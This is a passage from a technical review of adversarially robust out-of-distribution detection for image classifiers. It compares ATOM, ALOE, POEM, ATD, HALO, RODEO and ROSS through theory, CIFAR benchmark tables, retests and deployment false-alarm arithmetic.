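Chen and colleagues also prove that mining helps in a simplified setting. In-distribution inputs follow a d-dimensional Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ in each dimension. The detector accepts any input inside a ball of radius r centred at u. OOD inputs can follow any distribution that rarely produces inputs within a distance of σ√d + σγ + ε√d from μ.

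Samples from such a Gaussian mostly lie about σ√d from the mean, so a good ball has a slightly larger radius. The term ε√d is the furthest an attacker can move an input by changing each value by at most ε, and the remaining σγ is the safety margin. A ball centred on μ with radius σ√d + σγ wrongly rejects at most a fraction exp(−cγ²) of in-distribution inputs, where c is a constant, and accepts very few attacked OOD inputs.

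The difficulty is finding the centre, μ. The average of n in-distribution samples misses μ by about σ√(d/n), and the detector can tolerate an error of about σγ, so it needs roughly d/γ² samples. If there are also informative outliers, which lie on a sphere just outside the in-distribution data, the average only has to come within about σγ² of μ, which takes roughly d/γ⁴ samples. A second step then moves the centre to the point where a ball of fixed size around it contains the fewest perturbed outliers.

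A CIFAR image has d = 3,072 values. If γ = d<sup>1/8</sup> ≈ 2.7 and we ignore constants and logarithms, the number of in-distribution samples required falls from d<sup>3/4</sup> ≈ 413 to d<sup>1/2</sup> ≈ 55.

Mining is needed because most of a realistic auxiliary set is uninformative. In the model, a small share ν of the set lies on the useful sphere, an equal share is actually in-distribution, and the rest is obviously OOD. Without mining, the second step cannot distinguish good centres from bad ones. Mining keeps only the auxiliary points whose distance from the rough centre falls within a chosen interval. This removes the obvious outliers and most of the in-distribution points, much as ATOM discards both ends of its sorted list.

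The saving in labelled data may require an enormous number of outliers. Only outliers in one small cap of the sphere, in the direction of the error, reveal a misplaced centre, and that cap can hold an exponentially small share of all outliers. The general guarantee therefore requires a number of auxiliary samples that grows as exp(Cγ⁴), where C is an unspecified constant. In the example γ⁴ = √d ≈ 55, so even C = 1 would give about 10<sup>24</sup> images. Fewer might be enough, because the guarantee gives only a sufficient number.

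The number of auxiliary samples needed becomes polynomial if the informative outliers are spread uniformly over the sphere, because the learner can then average them to find the centre. It needs about d/(ν²γ²) samples, or roughly four million if 1% of the auxiliary set is informative. But real web images are unlikely to surround the in-distribution data so evenly.

The assumptions also require the attacker's perturbation size ε to be smaller than σγ²/(Cd), which is 0.0024σ/C in the example. Pixel values between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so even with C = 1 the limit is about 0.3/255, far below the 8/255 used in the experiments. A larger γ would permit larger perturbations, but mining would then save few examples. Any γ large enough to allow 8/255 makes d/γ² at most 16, so about 16 in-distribution images would be enough without any outliers. The theory illustrates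 why discarding both easy outliers and hidden in-distribution images can help, but it does not explain ATOM's results at 8/255.

### Later methods of outlier mining

Selecting outliers near the boundary has become an established branch of research on outlier exposure. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside mixing outliers with in-distribution images and designing new training losses. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) still uses the term "informative outlier mining", but to mean choosing a balanced mix of outliers for a classifier that has many training images of some classes and few of others.

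Li, who co-wrote ATOM, developed a direct successor with two new collaborators. *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) calls NTOM's selection greedy because it relies on a single estimate of the boundary. POEM maintains a probability distribution over possible boundaries, computed by Bayesian linear regression on the network's features. In each epoch, it draws one boundary at random from this distribution and trains on the 50,000 images closest to it, out of a pool of 400,000. This technique, known as Thompson sampling, sometimes selects images that the current best estimate would exclude.

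With ImageNet-RC as the auxiliary set, POEM reduced FPR95 on natural images from NTOM's 4.38% to 2.54% on CIFAR-10, and from 19.96% to 15.14% on CIFAR-100. Part of the gain came from a different training loss. When Ming and colleagues used NTOM's loss with POEM's selection, FPR95 was 2.81% and 17.11%, so the selection rule accounts for most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 and more than half on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, ordinary outlier exposure with random images scored 19.54%, slightly better than NTOM. POEM builds on ATOM's mining, but Ming and colleagues did not test its robustness to attack.

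POEM's advantage also depends on the auxiliary set. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *DOS* that greedy mining took nearly twice as many images from one cluster of similar outliers as from another. Their method groups the outliers by their features and takes the hardest from each group. On CIFAR-100 with TI-300K, a much smaller auxiliary set, this method reached an FPR95 of 24.4%, while random outlier exposure scored 47.1%, NTOM 50.2% and POEM 55.7%. With ImageNet-RC, POEM again did better than NTOM and random selection, at 6.9% against 8.0% and 10.0%.

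## Have the claims held up, and what can a deployed system rely on?

ALOE's published tests use perturbation budgets of at most 4/255, half the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, retrained ALOE at 8/255 and attacked it at the same budget. They attacked in-distribution images, OOD images, and both, and tested ATOM separately. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD datasets. ATOM and ATD use their own detection outputs, and the other methods use the largest softmax probability.

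| Training | No attack | Inlier attack | Outlier attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT (no outliers) | 77.0% | 56.0% | 54.8% | 32.5% |
| AOE | 78.0% | 54.4% | 52.7% | 28.5% |
| ALOE | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

HAT is a form of adversarial training for classifiers, and ATD is Azizmalayeri and colleagues' new method. When they attacked both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, every earlier method did worse than chance. The best of them reached 41.5% on CIFAR-10 and 36.3% on CIFAR-100.

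The two-sided attack is harsh because it moves both sets of scores towards each other, which effectively doubles the attacker's budget. Azizmalayeri and colleagues themselves consider one-sided attacks more reasonable in practice. On CIFAR-10, ALOE stays above chance under either one-sided attack, but only barely when the attacker perturbs OOD images. On CIFAR-100, with the same detection score, it falls to 43.8% under the inlier attack and 31.7% under the outlier attack.

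### What does the retest refute?

The study shows that ALOE's training recipe does not scale to larger perturbation budgets. Halving the attack from 8/255 to 4/255 raised ALOE's AUROC under the two-sided attack only to 37.3%. The study did not test whether ALOE's results at 1/255 can be reproduced, so it does not refute them.

The retest also weakens the case for ALOE's distinctive step, perturbing the auxiliary outliers. At 1/255, that step raised AUROC by about 13 points over AOE, which leaves the outliers clean. At 8/255, it added 0.2 points under the two-sided attack, and at 4/255 AOE did better than ALOE, with 51.4%. HAT, which uses no outliers, also beat ALOE under the two-sided attack.

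Some of this may come from the choice of images. ALOE's AUROC under the two-sided attack was about 50% on LSUN and iSUN, two sets of scene photographs, but between 19% and 23% on the other six datasets, which include birds, flowers and handwritten digits. Azizmalayeri and colleagues say their training outliers came from Food-101, a set of food photographs, but they also say they followed each earlier method's original guidelines, so it is unclear which outliers ALOE was trained on, and the choice can matter a great deal.

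The result for ATOM conflicts more directly with a published claim. Chen and colleagues reported an AUROC of 88.94% under outlier attacks at 8/255, but the retest found 44.7% at the same budget. The retest's larger number of attack steps, 100 instead of 40, is unlikely to explain the gap, because Chen and colleagues' own 100-step attack raised ATOM's FPR95 by only about six points. Different test images are a more likely cause, because ATOM's results had already varied widely between two versions of the same scene photographs.

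ATOM's collapse under inlier attacks is less surprising. It never trains on perturbed in-distribution images, and Chen and colleagues did not claim that it resists such attacks. But a user who reads only the ATOM paper could easily miss the weakness, because none of the paper's four tests modifies in-distribution images.

### ATD and HALO

ATD (Adversarially Trained Discriminator) separates the detector from the classifier. A network already trained with HAT extracts features from each image, and a second network, the discriminator, predicts whether those features come from an in-distribution image. A third network generates fake features meant to resemble in-distribution ones, which gives the discriminator more varied outliers than a fixed dataset would. During training, Azizmalayeri and colleagues perturb the real images, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, but not the generated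 features. ATD needs the robust features from HAT, because with features from an ordinary network, AUROC under the two-sided attack drops from 69.3% to 2.9%.

In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) object that ATOM and ACET protect only against outlier attacks. They illustrate this with a small network that separates points on a plane. Adversarial training on only in-distribution points or only outliers left the other group open to attack, while training on both protected both. This supports ALOE's basic idea, even though ALOE does poorly at 8/255.

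ALOE trains only on perturbed images. HALO trains on clean images too and adds a penalty for any change that a perturbation causes in the network's output:

labelled image: CE(F(x), y) + β · max<sub>δ</sub> KL(F(x), F(x+δ)) + γ · CE(F(x̃), ỹ)

auxiliary outlier: KL(F(x), uniform) + β · max<sub>δ</sub> KL(F(x), F(x+δ))

CE is the usual classification loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The first term in each line trains the network to classify the clean image correctly, and the second trains it to keep that answer stable within the budget. The last term on the labelled images moves x twice as far, to x̃ = x + 2δ, and trains the network to give x̃ the label ỹ that an ordinary classifier assigns to x + δ. This discourages the network from holding its answer fixed far beyond the budget, which tends to reduce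 accuracy on clean images.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained the methods below with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and a subset of ImageNet as the outliers. The table shows their AUROC figures averaged over six OOD datasets, with 40 attack steps at 8/255.

| Training | No attack | Inlier attack | Outlier attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 96.6% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 96.7% | 9.5% | 64.6% | 0.5% |
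| ALOE | 76.5% | 53.1% | 59.0% | 35.9% |
| ATD | 88.0% | 66.1% | 72.3% | 48.9% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 61.8% |

This second team used different outliers and test sets and found the same pattern for ALOE and ATOM. ATOM is excellent on clean images but has only some resistance to outlier attacks and almost none to inlier attacks. ALOE weakly resists both kinds of attack, at the expense of its performance on clean images. At an attack budget of 1/255, ATOM was slightly better than HALO against outlier attacks, so its weakness against them appears mainly at larger budgets.

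ATD's score under the two-sided attack is about 20 points lower here than in its own paper, partly because its original feature network had trained on extra images from the withdrawn 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. Lyons Keenan and colleagues removed that advantage in the main comparison. When they gave both methods the extra images, ATD averaged 59.1% under the two-sided attack and HALO averaged 60.8%. HALO's 13-point lead therefore depends heavily on the training data, although ATD's average is also raised considerably by one easy dataset, MNIST, where it scored 95.9%.

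HALO's robustness does not seem to come from a weak attack. Its average score barely changed between 40 and 120 attack steps, and attacks that did not use its gradients did less damage than PGD. But the method has trouble with harder classification tasks. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, none of the methods reached 50% under the two-sided attack. Azizmalayeri and colleagues had found a similar problem with Tiny ImageNet, where ALOE scored 0.5% at a budget of 4/255 while ATD scored 63.5%.

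### Making outliers to order

ATOM can only mine outliers from the auxiliary images available. If none of them resemble the in-distribution data, even the hardest may be too easy. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) replaced the outliers used to train ALOE and ATD with house numbers, handwritten digits or random noise. Both methods became much worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under attack.

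A simplified model shows why. Suppose in-distribution points cluster around 0 on a line, the test outliers cluster around 4, and both clusters have a standard deviation of 1. If the training outliers also cluster around 4, the best boundary is halfway, at 2. An attacker who can move a point by 0.5 then gets about 7% of test outliers accepted as in-distribution. If the training outliers cluster around 6 instead, the boundary moves to 3 and the attacker gets 31% accepted. Mirzaei and colleagues prove that, in this kind of setting, the total error under small attacks grows as the training outliers move further away. They also argue for varied training outliers, because outliers on one side of the data give little information about where the boundary should be on the other.

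RODEO generates its outliers from the in-distribution images. For a class such as "screw", it looks up words with related meanings, such as "nail", and adds descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw". It adds some noise to a real image, then uses an image generator to remove it while steering the result towards the new description. A filter discards generated images that match the original class too closely. The detector then trains adversarially on the real and generated images and, like ATOM, has an extra output for outliers.

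RODEO, which trains on generated outliers, had a negligible gain over ATD on CIFAR-10, scoring 69.5% against 69.1% under a two-sided attack with 1,000 steps. On CIFAR-100 it scored 64.7% against ATD's 54.8%. The benefit of generated outliers is clearer when the in-distribution images are unlike ordinary photographs. In tests under attack where a single class counted as in-distribution, training on ImageNet outliers gave 69.3% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as RODEO's 70.2%, but only 1.3% on head CT scans, where RODEO reached 68.6%. On photographs of industrial defects, RODEO reached only 14.9%.

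*RODEO*, by Mirzaei and colleagues, reports that on CIFAR-10 ALOE has an AUROC of 97.8% without an attack and 5.0% under attack, and ATOM has 82.7% and 24.4%. These entries are probably swapped, because Azizmalayeri and colleagues found nearly the reverse on CIFAR-10, while the two studies roughly agree on CIFAR-100. An appendix to *RODEO* also credits ALOE at one point with mining outliers, which is ATOM's technique.

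None of these methods is a clear overall winner. HALO and RODEO each lead in their own CIFAR-10 comparisons, but neither comparison includes the other method. Each comparison also comes from researchers proposing one of the methods compared.

### Is retraining necessary?

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute and doesn't help someone who wants to keep an already trained classifier. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, make this objection to ALOE and ATOM and propose ROSS, which changes only the detection score. ROSS makes 25 noisy copies of an input, scores each with an existing detector and takes the median. A small perturbation should shift the median less than it shifts a single score.

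ROSS also measures how much the scores vary between copies, since they tend to vary more for OOD images. If the median exceeds a threshold that 95% of in-distribution images pass, low variation raises the final score. Only images that already pass this threshold can get the bonus, so a system that uses the threshold as its cut-off would make the same decisions with the median alone, and the bonus can change decisions only at stricter cut-offs.

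On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best version of ROSS had an AUROC of about 59% under either one-sided attack. Without ROSS, the same detector had an AUROC of 36% under the inlier attack and 18% under the outlier attack. Even with ROSS, the detector would still accept 82% of attacked OOD images at the usual 95% threshold. Processing an image took about 1.2 times as long as with a simple softmax score.

Stoica and colleagues did not compare ROSS with ALOE or ATOM, and they acknowledge that adversarially trained defences may do better against stronger attacks. HALO scored 78% to 80% in tests with the same six OOD datasets, attack budget and number of attack steps. The comparison is only rough, but it suggests that retraining still improves robustness considerably.

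The attacks on ROSS were also relatively weak. In the main experiments, PGD targeted the original score and ignored the noise and the median. Stoica and colleagues tried an attack designed for ROSS and found it less effective, but they report only a brief test on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, with five noisy copies. I would want a much more thorough attack before relying on the 59% figure.

### From the benchmark to a real system

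Apart from ATOM's corruption test, the attacks in the ALOE and ATOM papers require the network's weights. Keeping the weights secret would weaken such attacks but not prevent them. In one of HALO's tests, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, a two-sided PGD attack on HALO itself reduced AUROC from 85.7% to 45.5%. Perturbations made for ATD reduced it to 69.2%, and an attack that used only HALO's outputs reduced it to 68.6%.

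The limit on how much each pixel value can change is harder to match to the traffic-sign example. A sticker on a sign changes a few pixels by far more than 8/255, so these tests don't cover it. Small changes to every pixel require control over the digital image, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues imagine an attacker inside a vehicle's camera feed. But someone with that much control could simply replace the mailbox with a picture of a stop sign. A small limit makes more sense where a person also sees the image and would notice a crude change, as might happen in medical diagnosis or content moderation.

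The main experiments also use 32-by-32 images and treat new classes as the only kind of shift. ATOM's corruption test covers only OOD images, so it does not show whether the detector would reject a stop sign in fog. Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite fog over a road as an OOD input that should make a car slow down, but a sign reader may need to accept a foggy sign. Whoever deploys the detector has to decide which behaviour is right and then test for it on bad-weather images of known objects.

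### How many alarms would be real?

Even a detector with excellent benchmark results can produce mostly false alarms when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are OOD, and ATOM performs as it did in its own CIFAR-10 tests. The second column assumes that an attacker perturbs every OOD input at 8/255.

| | No attack | Outlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs accepted | 17 | 206 |
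| OOD inputs rejected | 983 | 794 |
| Normal inputs rejected | 49,950 | 49,950 |
| Share of rejections that are really OOD | 1.9% | 1.6% |

The false alarms come from the threshold, which rejects 5% of normal inputs by design. Even if the detector caught every OOD image, only 2.0% of its alarms would be real. If one input in ten were OOD, about 69% of rejections would be correct with no attack, so the detector's practicality could depend on how common OOD inputs are. When they are rare, a system that asks a person for help after each rejection would need about 50,000 checks to find 983 unfamiliar inputs.

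Accepting 99.9% of normal inputs would reduce the false alarms to 999, but more OOD inputs would get through. FPR95 and AUROC do not show how many more, so an operator would have to measure the error rates at the threshold the system will use.

Inlier attacks could make the false alarms far worse. In HALO's tests, ATOM's AUROC under that attack averaged 9.5%, meaning an attacked normal image scored higher than a random OOD image less than one time in ten. A threshold that rejects at least 80% of unmodified OOD images would therefore accept at most 12% of the attacked normal images. An attacker who can alter ordinary inputs could thus trigger almost constant requests for help from a system using ATOM.

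There is little sign that anyone has tested these trade-offs in a working system. The OECD lists the code that Chen and colleagues released for ALOE in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but the entry has no use cases, and the OECD says it does not vet or endorse the tools.
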